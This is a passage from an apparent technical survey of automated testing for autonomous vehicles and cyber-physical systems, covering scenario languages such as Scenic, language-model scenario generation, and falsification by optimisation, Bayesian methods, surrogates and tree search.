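| Environment | weather, lighting | 7 |

The overview lists no layers for one of the generators. The other 31 could not have found a fault in how a car reacts to newly placed roadworks, no matter how good their search methods were.

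### Scenarios written as programs

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, present a programming language for logical scenarios. A Scenic program places objects, gives them behaviours and leaves some values random, so one program stands for many test cases. Here is a simplified program for the crossing:

```
model scenic.domains.driving.model

behavior StepOut(trigger, speed):
    while (distance from self to ego) > trigger:
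        wait
    take SetWalkingSpeedAction(speed)

ego = Car
walker = Pedestrian offset by (Range(2, 4), Range(20, 40)),
    facing 90 deg relative to ego,
    with behavior StepOut(Range(10, 30), Range(1, 3))

require (distance from ego to intersection) > 50
require[0.8] (distance from ego to walker) < 30
```

`ego` is the car under test, which its own software drives. The program sets no starting position for the car, so Scenic uses its default for cars and places it at a random point on a road, facing the direction of traffic. The pedestrian stands 2 to 4 metres to the right of the car and 20 to 40 metres ahead, facing the road. `Range` makes every value in the interval equally likely. Once the car comes within the trigger distance, the pedestrian starts walking at 1 to 3 metres per second.

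The first `require` is a hard constraint, which every test must satisfy. The second is a soft constraint, which *Scenic* (2018), the paper that introduced the language, defines as one that the sampler enforces with probability 0.8 and otherwise ignores. Even when the sampler ignores it, about half of the random positions are closer than 30 metres, so roughly 90% of the tests will satisfy it.

To produce a test case, Scenic draws a value for every random quantity in the starting scene and checks the constraints, including built-in ones such as that objects do not overlap. If a check fails, it discards the scene and draws again. Fremont and colleagues speed this up by working out beforehand which regions can never satisfy the constraints and excluding them. Once a scene passes, the simulation starts. At each time step, Scenic determines each behaviour's next action, passes the actions to the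 simulator and reads back the new positions.

Constraints can also cover the whole run. With `require always`, Scenic abandons a simulation as soon as the condition fails and samples a new one. This takes far more computation than rejecting a starting scene, because the simulator has already run part of the simulation.

A Scenic program's author chooses its distributions. A program might, for example, sample a pedestrian's speed uniformly from 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, although real pedestrians do not walk at these speeds equally often. The share of sampled tests that fail is therefore not in itself the probability of failure in the real world.

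### Connecting a program to a monitor and a search

*VERIFAI* (2019) describes a toolkit that combines such a program with a monitor and a search method. The tester supplies a Scenic program or a list of parameter ranges, along with a property given as a metric temporal logic formula, a numerical score or monitoring code. VerifAI then runs the test loop and collects the counterexamples in a table, which it can analyse for features that tend to accompany failures.

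A plain Scenic program draws each test without using earlier results. The tester can mark selected values as external, for instance by writing `VerifaiRange(10, 30)` for the trigger distance, so that VerifAI can use the monitor's earlier results to choose them. Its cross-entropy sampler, for example, starts with a chosen distribution and shifts it towards values that led to violations. If most violations occur when the pedestrian steps out between 12 and 15 metres from the car, later tests will concentrate in that range. Values still written as `Range` keep their fixed distributions.

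Early versions of the toolkit used a form of Scenic that could only describe starting scenes. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) added full support for behaviours, so the search could also vary what other road users do during a run. Fremont and colleagues mention industrial case studies that used the two tools together on a Boeing aircraft navigation system and on Baidu's Apollo. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) took tests from the simulator to a real track.

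Car makers and simulator vendors often exchange scenarios in the OpenSCENARIO formats, which the industry standards body ASAM maintains. OpenSCENARIO XML mostly describes concrete scenarios, while OpenSCENARIO DSL can leave values open, much as Scenic does. A companion format, OpenDRIVE, describes the roads.

### Paths through a model of the surroundings

A random range varies the pedestrian's walking speed, but the pedestrian in the program above always does the same things in the same order. Model-based test generation varies the order of events. The tester models the system's surroundings as a state machine, and a tool turns paths through it into tests.

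For the crossing, the states could be pavement, kerb, near lane, far lane and opposite pavement. Four transitions take the pedestrian straight across, and two more let the pedestrian step back from the near lane to the kerb and from the kerb to the pavement. Two tests cover all six transitions. In the first, the pedestrian crosses; in the second, the pedestrian enters the near lane, turns round and walks away. The original crossing generator could not produce the second behaviour. Because the pedestrian can turn back repeatedly, there are infinitely many paths, so the tester needs a rule for when to stop generating tests, such as using every transition at least once. Coverage-driven testing of robots relies on such rules.

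A path fixes the order of events but not their timing. A timed automaton adds clocks to the state machine, so it can require the pedestrian to leave the kerb between 1 and 4 seconds after reaching it. Each path then works like a logical scenario, and a search can choose the exact times. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites older work that generated tests for autonomous systems from state machines and from Petri nets, which are diagrams suited to activities that run at the same time. The modeller has to think of every state, so no test will include a pedestrian who trips and lies in the road until the modeller adds that state.

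### Tests derived from the dynamics

A model of how the robot moves can also generate tests. In *Barrier-Based Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Timed Reach-Avoid Specifications* (Akella, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2023), the robot must reach a goal within a time limit while always avoiding certain regions. The method needs the equations that link the robot's commands to its motion, but no knowledge of the controller that chooses the commands.

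It builds on control barrier functions. Such a function h is zero or more wherever the robot is safe and negative elsewhere. At the crossing, h could be the gap minus 1 metre. When time advances in steps, the robot must always have a command available that satisfies

h(next state) − h(current state) ≥ −α(h(current state))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and, for positive h, α(h) < h. If α(h) = h/2, a robot with h = 4 may let it fall to 2 in the next step, then to 1, then to 0.5. It can approach the boundary of the safe region but never cross it.

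Akella and colleagues use these functions to score how difficult each possible test is at the robot's current state. A test could be, for instance, a position for an obstacle. It is difficult if even the best available command leaves little room to meet the specification. Their procedure picks the most difficult test and repeats the choice as the robot moves, so the test adapts during the run. They prove that every state has a hardest test by this measure. They applied the method in simulation and to a four-legged robot that had to avoid moving obstacles.

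The same tests can serve as a benchmark for different controllers, because they depend only on the robot's dynamics. But a controller may fail in situations that the dynamics make easy. For example, a car whose image classifier misses pedestrians in dark coats can hit one on an open road with plenty of space to stop, and the equations of motion don't describe the classifier's errors. The basic procedure also considers only the current difficulty, although an easier obstacle now might lead to a harder situation later. Akella and colleagues partly address this with a discrete-time version that looks ahead.

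### Generators trained on recorded traffic

Recorded traffic can provide realistic movements without the need to write each behaviour by hand. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 studies that used generative models to test self-driving software. Of these, 70 generated scenarios. Large language models appeared in 33 studies and diffusion models in 28.

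A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data in many small steps. Trained on recorded journeys, it can produce the paths of several vehicles at once. DiffScene, one of the systems in the review, first learns ordinary, safe driving. When it generates paths, it steers them towards higher risk and towards keeping the tested car from completing its task, while favouring paths that are physically realistic and obey traffic rules. STRIVE, an earlier system that uses a different kind of network, starts from a recorded scene and alters the other vehicles' future movements until they cause a collision, while penalising movements that would be unusual in its training data.

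These generators are worse at simulating behaviour that is rare in their data. Song and colleagues report that the diffusion-based system DragTraffic performs worse with cyclists, who are underrepresented in its training data. This weakness is a serious problem for testing because rare behaviour causes many of the failures that testers look for.

The review gives no overall rate of useful tests. The studies used more than 160 metrics, and relatively few studies ran a simulator. Nearly every study reported that its method outperformed those it was compared with, but the varied metrics make it hard to tell which generators are best at revealing failures.

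### Language models as scenario writers

A language model can turn a description in words into a Scenic program, but the program may not compile. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) cites an evaluation on 100 cases in which 9% of the programs compiled when the model received only the request. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, 90% compiled, but considerably fewer of those programs produced a valid simulation.

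*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used harder descriptions, taken mostly from United Nations vehicle regulations and American crash data. The system splits a description into the road, the tested car, the other objects and the conditions for starting and stopping. It then writes the code for one part at a time, using the code written so far and similar examples as context. It produced a program that compiled for 94 of 123 descriptions, compared with 37 for assembling programs from stored fragments and 20 for writing the whole program at once. On the paper's accuracy score for the whole framework, it reached 58%, compared with 11% for each alternative.

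A program that compiles can still describe the wrong test. Song and colleagues list cases in which language models added traffic lights that nobody had requested or got the number of lanes wrong. They also report that the models are poor at making small numerical changes, which a search needs when it is close to a failure. One system therefore switches between the language model and random changes, depending on how promising a scenario looks.

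Another option is to have the language model describe the scenario without writing the code. Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, had GPT-4o mini read American crash reports, including the sketches, and fill in a fixed form with the weather, road, vehicles and broken traffic laws. A template then turned the form into a Scenic program. On 50 reports, the weather and road entries always matched a human's, and the vehicle entries were 97% accurate. Each program produced 2,000 variations, which were used to test the open-source driving software Autoware.

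The monitor recorded one to three traffic violations in each of six example scenarios. Safa and colleagues conclude that the scenarios consistently trigger the intended violations, but these counts do not show what share of the 2,000 variations failed. They are also weak evidence about Autoware when the scenario itself imposes the violation, as in one example where the test reproduces a brake failure by forcing a vehicle into a junction. The variations are also narrow. A speed of 10 metres per second becomes a range from 8 to 12, and the program uses 10 whenever the report gives no speed.

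Language models can also modify a scenario that already works. *FaultGene* (2026) takes a Scenic program and a description of a fault, including its start time and severity, and adds the fault while preserving the road layout and the road users. Its checks exclude runs that only look like failures, for example because the simulation ended early or the fault never occurred.

Some newer simulators use a neural network to generate the surroundings during the run, in response to what the tested car does. A request for a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night may produce a daytime scene with no pedestrian. Cui and colleagues sent 360 requests to one such simulator and got all the evidence they needed from 304, or 84%. Even a complete run can contain a collision caused by an error in the generated world, so they check each apparent failure before counting it.

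### Keeping the tests realistic

A generator scored on causing collisions will cause unrealistic ones unless something prevents it. Song and colleagues describe results from the diffusion-based generator SAFE-SIM in which the tested car was not at fault, and others in which the attacking vehicle hit someone else first.

The most basic constraint is that movements must be physically possible. The generator RADE compares each predicted movement with a library of movements from real vehicles, which rules out impossible turns and accelerations. Traffic law is another constraint. CTG generates several possible paths for a vehicle and keeps the one that best satisfies the rules the user has chosen. In Scenic, a tester can write lawful behaviour directly into the other vehicles or use `require always` to reject any run in which one of them breaks a rule. Some studies also check whether the tested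 car had any plausible way to avoid a collision, because a test that no driver could pass is unfair.

Requiring other road users to obey the law makes a counterexample harder to dismiss, but it also excludes real dangers from the tests. One of the crashes that Safa and colleagues reconstructed happened because a driver fell asleep and drifted across the centre line into an oncoming car. A generator that only allows lawful traffic could not produce that test. A tester can instead permit specific violations that drivers and pedestrians are known to commit, and limit how many occur in one run.

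## Finding a violation by optimisation or by learning a model of the system

Every point in the automatic transmission's ten-dimensional box of throttle and brake values is a test case with its own robustness, but a tester can find that robustness only by running the simulator. If c(**x**) stands for the robustness of the trace f(**x**), falsification becomes a minimisation problem:

find the **x** with the smallest c(**x**)

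*Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) traces this idea to Fainekos and Pappas's 2009 work on robustness. The search can stop as soon as c(**x**) is negative, because any violation is sufficient.

Many optimisation methods follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a function falls fastest. Calculating it requires the equations that lead from the input to the score, which a black box does not provide. A tester could estimate the gradient by changing each value slightly and simulating again, but for the transmission this takes 11 runs per step. Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, tested a satellite model with 64 input values. Simulating one day of flight takes about 84 minutes, so a single gradient estimate would take nearly four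 days.

The estimate can also be misleading, because the score has kinks and can jump when a small change in throttle makes the car shift gear at a different moment. Even an exact gradient leads only to the nearest local minimum, a test case that scores lower than its neighbours but may be far from any violation. Corso and colleagues expect complex systems to have many local minima, so they favour methods that can escape them. Most of these methods use a mathematical rule to choose the next test case, but Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a language model.

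### Simulated annealing and evolutionary search

The simplest alternative to using a gradient is to try random points or the corners of the box, where every value is at one end of its range. The transmission has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners, and one of them, full throttle with no brake, breaks the 120 mph limit. In *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramezani (2022) notes that extreme values often falsify requirements and presents a line-search method that tries them first. Corners are less useful for the requirement that applies only while the engine stays below 3,000 rpm. For that requirement, ATheNA's developers use a hand-written guide that targets an average throttle of 45%.

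Simulated annealing is a random walk through the box that usually moves towards lower scores:

1. Simulate a random test case **x**.
2. Change **x** at random to get **x′**, and simulate that.
3. If **x′** violates the property, return it.
4. If **x′** scores no higher than **x**, continue from **x′**. If it scores higher, continue from **x′** with probability exp(−β·(c(**x′**) − c(**x**))), and otherwise stay at **x**.
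5. Go back to step 2, raising β from time to time.

Suppose the current run peaks at 110 mph, so its robustness against the 120 mph limit is 10. A random change produces a run that peaks at 113, with a robustness of 7, and the search moves there. The next change produces a peak of 108 and a robustness of 12, an increase of 5. With β = 0.2, the search accepts this worse run with probability exp(−1), or about 37%. Later, with β = 1, it would accept the same step with probability exp(−5), or about 0.7%. The search can therefore leave a local minimum early on by passing through worse test cases, and later it moves mostly to better ones.

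The right β depends on the units of the score. An increase of 50 rpm is minor for an engine, but with β = 0.2 the probability of accepting it is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The search then almost never accepts a worse run and gets stuck in the first local minimum it reaches. If β is too small, the search accepts nearly every run and is little better than random testing. Simulated annealing also generates the next test from the current run alone, so most of the information from earlier simulations goes unused.

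Random changes often take values outside their permitted ranges, particularly when several values are near their limits. In 2013, Abbas and colleagues avoided this by choosing a random direction, calculating how far the search could move in that direction while staying within the ranges, and picking a random distance up to that limit. But if the throttle is near its maximum and the direction raises it, the whole step has to be short, even if the brake could change much more. Aerts and colleagues later chose the distance separately for each value. They also added an outer search over the number of time steps in the input, because some faults appear only when the input changes quickly enough.

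Evolutionary algorithms work with a population of test cases. In each generation, they simulate the test cases, favour those with low scores, combine pairs of them into new test cases and make random changes to the new ones. Zhao and colleagues used such an algorithm for embedded control systems in 2003. It combined two inputs either by joining a stretch of one to a stretch of the other or by averaging their values.

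The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) draws test cases from a bell-shaped probability distribution instead of combining pairs of them. It simulates a batch of test cases and ranks them by robustness, then moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones and stretches it in the directions where it found improvements. If the best runs combine early throttle with little braking, the next batch will contain more runs like that. Because CMA-ES uses only the ranking, the search is unaffected by converting the score from revolutions per minute to revolutions per hour or by replacing the robustness ρ with −exp(−ρ).

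As the search proceeds, the distribution usually shrinks around one promising region. If that region contains no violation, the search has to restart elsewhere. Each generation also needs a batch of simulations. Corso and colleagues point out that evolutionary algorithms have no convergence guarantees but can work well on very large input spaces, such as those for aircraft that must detect and avoid one another.

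These methods get no guidance where the score is flat, as it is for the requirements about staying in gear. Simulated annealing then moves at random, and CMA-ES ranks its batch arbitrarily.

Evolutionary algorithms can also search for descriptions of failures. Corso and Kochenderfer evolved short temporal-logic formulas about the disturbances and scored each formula by the average result of test cases that satisfied it. A successful formula describes many counterexamples, so an engineer can see what they have in common.

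Breach (2010) and S-TaLiRo (2011) established optimisation as the standard approach. The user gives either tool a system, often a Simulink model, a temporal logic formula, and the range and control points of each input. The tool computes the robustness of every run and searches until it finds a violation or reaches its search limit. S-TaLiRo offers methods including simulated annealing and random sampling. Breach offers simulated annealing, CMA-ES and a version of Nelder–Mead, which keeps a small cluster of test cases and repeatedly replaces the worst one.

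Many newer tools build on S-TaLiRo or Breach. ARIsTEO and ATheNA extend S-TaLiRo, and ForeSee extends Breach. *PSY-TaLiRo* (2021) presents Ψ-TaLiRo, a Python counterpart of S-TaLiRo in which users can replace the optimiser, the monitor or the connection to the system under test.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses all earlier runs to choose the next one. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the robustness of every untested test case and attaches a standard deviation to each prediction. The model assumes that similar test cases have similar robustness, so its predictions are more certain close to tests that the tester has already run. The procedure is:

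1. Simulate a few random test cases.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to their scores.
3. Choose the test case with the largest expected gain.
4. Simulate it. If it violates the property, return it; otherwise, add its score to the data and go back to step 2.

A common measure of gain is expected improvement, the average amount by which the new run would lower the best score so far, counting a worse run as zero. Suppose the best score is 10. The model predicts a score of 9 for test case A, with a standard deviation of 1, and 14 for test case B, with a standard deviation of 8. The expected improvement is about 1.1 for A and 1.6 for B, so the search picks B even though its predicted score is worse.

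A tester mainly wants a negative score, and A and B differ far more in their chance of giving one. That chance is about 4% for B and practically zero for A. Ramezani therefore adapted Bayesian optimisation to look for violations instead of the lowest possible score. Her version also lets the tester supply prior knowledge.

In *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems*, Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi (2017) chose test cases directly by their chance of violation. In each round, their program spreads candidate test cases evenly over the box, calculates each one's chance of a negative score and draws one at random, favouring those with higher chances. It starts with constant inputs and gradually adds control points. It can also move these points in time, so a few of them can produce the two-second press of the brake that three fixed points could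 not.

When a formula has several parts, the program fits a separate Gaussian process to each part and combines the probabilities. For "φ and χ", it multiplies the probability that φ holds by the probability that χ holds. In a toy problem with two parts, this reduced the average number of evaluations from 55 to 17.

Silvetti and colleagues compared their method with S-TaLiRo on a version of the automatic transmission, running each search 50 times. For S-TaLiRo, they used the best of three search methods for each requirement. The table gives the average number of simulations before a violation.

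| Requirement | Silvetti and colleagues | S-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at most 160 and engine at most 4,500 rpm for 30 seconds | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| If the engine stays at or below 4,500 rpm for 30 seconds, speed at most 75 for the first 10 | 3.2 | 12.8 |
| The same with 4,000 rpm | 8.5 | 43.1 |
| If speed exceeds 80 within 10 seconds, engine at most 4,500 rpm for 30 seconds | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| The same with a speed of 90 | 7.7 | 11.0 |

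All five requirements were easy to break, and for two of them S-TaLiRo's best method was plain random sampling, so the results provide little evidence about rare failures. The new method reduced the number of simulations most on the third requirement, but it took 9.1 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 for S-TaLiRo, because fitting the Gaussian processes took longer than the avoided simulations would have. If S-TaLiRo spent nearly all its time simulating, each run took about 0.11 seconds. On that assumption, the new method would be faster if each run took more than about a quarter of a second, as it would in most driving simulators.

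A variation of the method reduces vacuous passes. For a requirement with a condition, it uses a Gaussian process to find inputs likely to meet the condition, then chooses the next test from among them. On one requirement that the transmission cannot violate, 87% of the sampled inputs met the condition, compared with 43% for an earlier Gaussian-process method.

Bayesian optimisation becomes less effective as the number of input values grows, because the known runs cover less and less of the box. Fitting the model also becomes slower with each added run. The SOAR method keeps one Gaussian process for the whole box and fits others to small regions, moving to a new region when the search in the current one stops improving. Sudden jumps in the score are also a problem, because the model predicts similar scores for neighbouring test cases and may predict a pass with high confidence right next to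 a failure.

Some systems have both a quick, rough simulator and a slow, accurate one. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2022) lets the search choose the simulator as well as the test case, so it can explore with the quick one and save the slow one for promising cases.

### Several requirements at once

A single simulation gives a score for every requirement on the system. The competition has ten requirements for the transmission, so running a separate search for each wastes most of these scores. Joining the requirements with "and" and minimising the robustness of the result brings back the scale problem, because the combined robustness is the smallest margin, and an engine margin of 500 has no effect on it when the speed margin is 5.

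The minBO algorithm, by Mathesen and colleagues, fits a separate Gaussian process to each requirement and uses all of them to choose the next test. According to *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022), minBO never did worse in its original experiments than a similar search that used only the lowest score, and it did significantly better where the requirements had different scales.

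Ψ-TaLiRo includes ConBO-LS, a conjunctive method that uses dependencies between requirements. For example, a run that brings the car close to its speed limit may also provide information about the engine limit. The method concentrates on the requirements that look easiest to violate. Once it finds a violation of one, it removes that requirement and continues with the rest. With only one requirement, it is ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

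Khandait and colleagues report that the tool's competition settings were 100 initial samples and at most 1,500 simulations for all of a model's requirements together, whereas other tools could use 1,500 for each requirement. Sharing runs can save many simulations, but the search may direct few of them at a requirement that looks hard to violate.

Part-X, another method in Ψ-TaLiRo, uses local Gaussian processes to divide the box into smaller regions and identify where the robustness is negative. It can therefore map the failing regions instead of returning a single counterexample. It assumes only that the robustness is locally continuous, so it can handle jumps in its value.

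### Searching a learned copy of the system

*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) distinguishes between surrogates of the score and surrogates of the system's dynamics. The Gaussian processes above predict only a score, whereas a surrogate of the dynamics predicts how the system will move. A tester can therefore search the dynamics surrogate thousands of times with little computation and reuse it for other requirements.

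ARIsTEO, the tool that Menghi and colleagues built for slow simulations such as the satellite's, works in a loop:

1. Run the real model a few times and fit a surrogate to the recorded inputs and outputs.
2. Use S-TaLiRo to search the surrogate for a violation.
3. Run the resulting test case on the real model. If it violates the requirement there too, return it.
4. Otherwise, add the new run to the data, refit the surrogate and go back to step 2.

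The surrogate can be very simple. In the competition, ARIsTEO used a linear formula that predicts the next output from two earlier outputs and two earlier inputs, and fitted the first version to a single run of the real model. The surrogate's counterexamples are often spurious (the real model passes the same test), but each spurious one shows where the surrogate is wrong. The loop resembles a model-checking technique that searches a simplified model and adds detail to it whenever a counterexample is spurious.

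On five public models, ARIsTEO found 24% more violations than S-TaLiRo and took 31% less time to find them. The satellite tests covered three requirements on two versions of the model, including a requirement that the satellite's orientation stay within 2 degrees of its target for 24 hours. ARIsTEO found a violation in every case, in four hours on average, while S-TaLiRo found none within four hours. Each simulation took 84 minutes, so S-TaLiRo could complete only two in that time, which gave it almost no chance to search.

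The loop corrects false alarms much more reliably than missed failures. If the surrogate wrongly predicts a violation, the next real run exposes the error, but the search is unlikely to test a part of the box that the surrogate wrongly predicts is safe. A linear surrogate is especially likely to miss a fault that depends on a sudden change, such as a gear shift.

FReaK, which Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues presented in 2024, uses a linear model that can represent some nonlinear behaviour. It relies on an idea named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman: a nonlinear system can become linear if its description includes additional quantities. Take a system with two variables:

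next x = a·x
next y = b·y + x²

The square makes the second rule nonlinear. If z = x² is a third variable, the rules become

next x = a·x
next y = b·y + z
next z = a²·z

and all three are linear. Real systems seldom have a short list of extra quantities that works exactly, so FReaK fits an approximate model to recorded runs.

With a linear model, a solver can find the worst input without sampling. Each predicted speed is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A trace breaks the 120 mph limit if the speed exceeds 120 at any moment, and a 0-or-1 variable for each moment can mark whether the solver has chosen it as a moment when the speed must exceed 120. This makes the search a mixed-integer linear program, which has both numerical and 0-or-1 variables. FReaK runs the solution on the real system and refits the model if the violation does not occur there. The answer can be wrong where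 the linear approximation is inaccurate, and long traces and nested formulas need many 0-or-1 variables, which can make the program slow to solve. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues cite a faster successor that uses linear relaxations.

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) describes FlexiFal, which offers two kinds of surrogate. The first is a neural network that predicts the system's state from its starting conditions, its inputs and the time. Because the tester knows every weight in this network, they can compute its gradients. FlexiFal can then use existing attack algorithms, which follow the gradient to find inputs that produce a forbidden output. It can also use tools designed to verify neural networks.

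Training the network is slow. For the transmission, Kundu and colleagues took about 21 minutes to generate 10 million data points and another four hours to train the network. This method can only check whether the system reaches a set of unsafe states, so it does not cover all of STL. When a counterexample is spurious, FlexiFal excludes that input and searches again without retraining the network. If the network is wrong about a whole region, neighbouring inputs may produce one false alarm after another.

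FlexiFal's other surrogate is a decision tree that predicts robustness from the inputs. Each branch checks a condition, such as whether the first throttle value is above 80, and each leaf gives the average robustness of the runs that reach it. The program picks a leaf with a negative average or, if there is none, the leaf closest to zero. It then runs random tests whose inputs meet the conditions on the path to that leaf, and retrains the tree with the results if it needs more counterexamples.

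Engineers can read these conditions as a rough explanation of when the system fails. But a leaf's average can hide a few failures among many safe runs. The tree also tests one value at a time, so it needs many branches to represent a fault that depends on the difference between two throttle values.

### Black-box checking

A surrogate with a finite number of states can be simple enough for model checking. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis introduced this combination of learning and model checking, called black-box checking, in 1999. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) applies it to cyber-physical systems in a tool called FalCAuN.

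Continuous signals must first be converted into sequences of symbols. In the 2026 competition, FalCAuN set the transmission's inputs every two seconds and allowed throttle values of 0, 50 and 100 and brake values of 0 and 325, which gives six possible inputs per step. The outputs become yes-or-no facts taken from the formula, such as whether the speed is below 120. A 30-second run still has 6¹⁵ possible input sequences, or about 470 billion, but a small state machine can describe the responses to all of them if many sequences leave the car in a similar condition.

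To learn the machine, FalCAuN sends chosen input sequences to the simulator and records the outputs. It treats two sequences as leading to the same state as long as the system responds identically to everything that follows them in the tests so far. If a later run reveals a difference, it splits the state in two. The complete procedure is:

1. Learn a state machine from simulations.
2. Use a model checker to look for an input sequence that makes the machine violate the property.
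3. If there is one, replay it on the real system. A real violation ends the search, while a spurious one shows an error in the machine, so go back to step 1.
4. If the machine satisfies the property, look for an input to which the machine and the system respond differently. If one turns up, use it to improve the machine and repeat the check. Otherwise, report that the system passes.

Waga's main contribution was to step 4. Random tests are bad at finding rare differences between the system and the machine. If the machine cannot violate the property, any input that makes the system violate it reveals a difference. FalCAuN therefore looks for differences by minimising robustness, for example with a genetic algorithm.

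The model checker's proof in step 2 is only about the learned machine. It applies to the system only if the two behave identically, which no finite number of tests can establish for a black box of unknown size. If the tester knows an upper limit on the system's number of states, established methods can determine whether they do, but the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of states that the machine might still be missing. With six inputs, ten possibly missing states multiply the number of tests by about 60 million. A car whose speed varies continuously has no upper limit on its number of states. Waga therefore writes that the final "pass" is not always correct and uses black-box checking only as a testing method.

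Even an exact machine would describe only inputs that FalCAuN can express, which exclude a throttle held at 45% or a brake press that begins halfway through a step. The tool can also report a false counterexample if a formula requires a gap to exceed 8 at some point and the gap does so only between two samples. Khandait and colleagues say that the current version also records the highest and lowest values between control points, which prevents this error unless the formula contains nested temporal operators.

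A learned machine does not depend on any one requirement, so it is most useful when there are many to check. For example, engineers who are unsure where to set a limit may want to check a series of values. In Waga's experiments on the transmission, FalCAuN with a genetic algorithm falsified more requirements on average than Breach and scaled better with the number of requirements. However, Breach could choose any value at 30 control points, while FalCAuN used only the ends of each pedal's range. Since extreme values often cause violations, some of FalCAuN's advantage may have come from this restriction.

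### Searching one part of the formula at a time

ForeSee tackles the scale problem by measuring one part of the formula numerically and checking only whether other parts are true or false. Its search therefore never has to compare rpm with miles per hour. The developers call this QB-robustness, for quantitative and Boolean.

To violate the requirement "if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, the speed must stay below 35", a run has to keep the engine below 3,000 rpm and still reach a speed of 35. ForeSee could begin by lowering the engine's peak or by raising the car's speed. Because the better option isn't known in advance, ForeSee arranges the options as a tree that follows the structure of the formula, and explores it with Monte Carlo tree search. At the end of a path, it runs CMA-ES on the chosen part of the formula for up to ten generations and uses the result to rate the path.

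The rule for choosing a path combines past results with a bonus for paths that ForeSee has rarely tried:

average result + 0.2 · √(2 ln N / n)

Here N is the total number of attempts and n is the number on that path. If one path has averaged 0.6 over eight attempts and another 0.5 over two, their ratings are about 0.75 and 0.80, so ForeSee tries the second path next. Each attempt takes many simulations, and most of these are wasted when most paths don't lead to a violation. The tree doesn't help with a formula that has a single inequality, such as the 120 mph limit, because there are no parts to choose between.

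### Adding an engineer's own score

ATheNA lets engineers add what they know about a system to the score. Formica, Fan and Menghi (2022), in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions*, combine robustness with a hand-written score:

combined score = p · robustness + (1 − p) · hand-written score

The weight p lies between 0 and 1. For the speed limit, the hand-written score could be the average brake value minus the average throttle value. Minimising it steers the search towards pressing the throttle and releasing the brake, which any driver would try first. This score also changes with the input where the formula's robustness is flat.

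The combined score can be negative without a violation. The run that peaked at 119.6 mph had a robustness of 0.4 and an average throttle of about 42. If the brake was off throughout, its combined score with p = 0.5 is about −21, even though the car stayed within the limit. The tester therefore has to check the robustness separately before accepting a counterexample.

Formica and colleagues compared ATheNA with S-TaLiRo on 39 combinations of requirements and input ranges from the 2021 competition. Two versions of ATheNA, which combined the scores differently, produced 7.9% and 11.9% more failure-revealing tests than S-TaLiRo. They outperformed the hand-written scores alone by similar margins, so both kinds of score contributed. ATheNA also found violations in a car's electrical control software and in a model of a mechanical ventilator.

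A hand-written score can misdirect the search if the engineer is wrong about the fault. It can also make the testing less black-box. For the 2026 competition, ATheNA's developers wrote their scores by reverse-engineering the models. Their score for the first-gear requirement directs the first three throttle values towards 35%, 0% and 50%, which comes close to specifying the test case. An engineer who knows the system well may be able to write such a score, but a tester with access only to a simulator's inputs and outputs usually cannot.

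## Building a failure step by step: tree search and learned adversaries

A search that picks a whole test case at once fixes every disturbance before the run starts. At the crossing, it decides when the pedestrian will speed up without knowing where the car will be by then. A tester can instead advance the simulator one time step at a time and choose each disturbance after seeing how the car has reacted so far. The function f then turns one state and one disturbance into the next state:

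sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, xₜ)

Many complete sequences of disturbances begin in the same way, so a step-by-step search can keep a promising beginning and vary only what follows.

### What the simulator has to allow

Corso and colleagues compare the methods by what they require of the simulator:

| Method | What the simulator must allow |
|---|---|
| Optimisation over whole test cases | Run a complete test case and return a score |
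| Rapidly exploring random trees | Report the state, and either resume from an earlier state or replay a run exactly |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Replay a run exactly |
| Deep reinforcement learning | Reset, advance one step at a time and, usually, report the state |

Replaying a simulation from the beginning is much slower than resuming it from a saved state. If a tree has 1,000 nodes at an average depth of 50 steps, and the search tries one disturbance per node, it simulates about 1,000 steps by resuming but about 50,000 by replaying.

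The extra access is worthwhile when runs are long and the state shows how close the system is to a violation. Optimisation over whole test cases is better if the simulator does not expose its state, or if a few control points are enough to cause a violation.

### Rapidly exploring random trees

A rapidly exploring random tree (RRT) comes from robot path planning, where it finds a route to a goal. In testing, the goal is a failure and the disturbances do the steering. The procedure is:

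1. Start a tree whose only node is the initial state.
2. Pick a random target state, for example a car 5 metres from the crossing at 8 metres per second with the pedestrian in the near lane.
3. Find the node in the tree that is closest to the target.
4. Try several disturbances from that node for one time step, and keep the one that ends closest to the target.
5. Add the resulting state to the tree and check the property on the path that leads to it. If the path violates the property, return its disturbances as a counterexample. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

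The tree rarely reaches a target exactly, and some targets are unreachable. The targets are chosen at random to spread the tree out. Most fall in large unexplored regions, so the tree tends to grow towards those regions.

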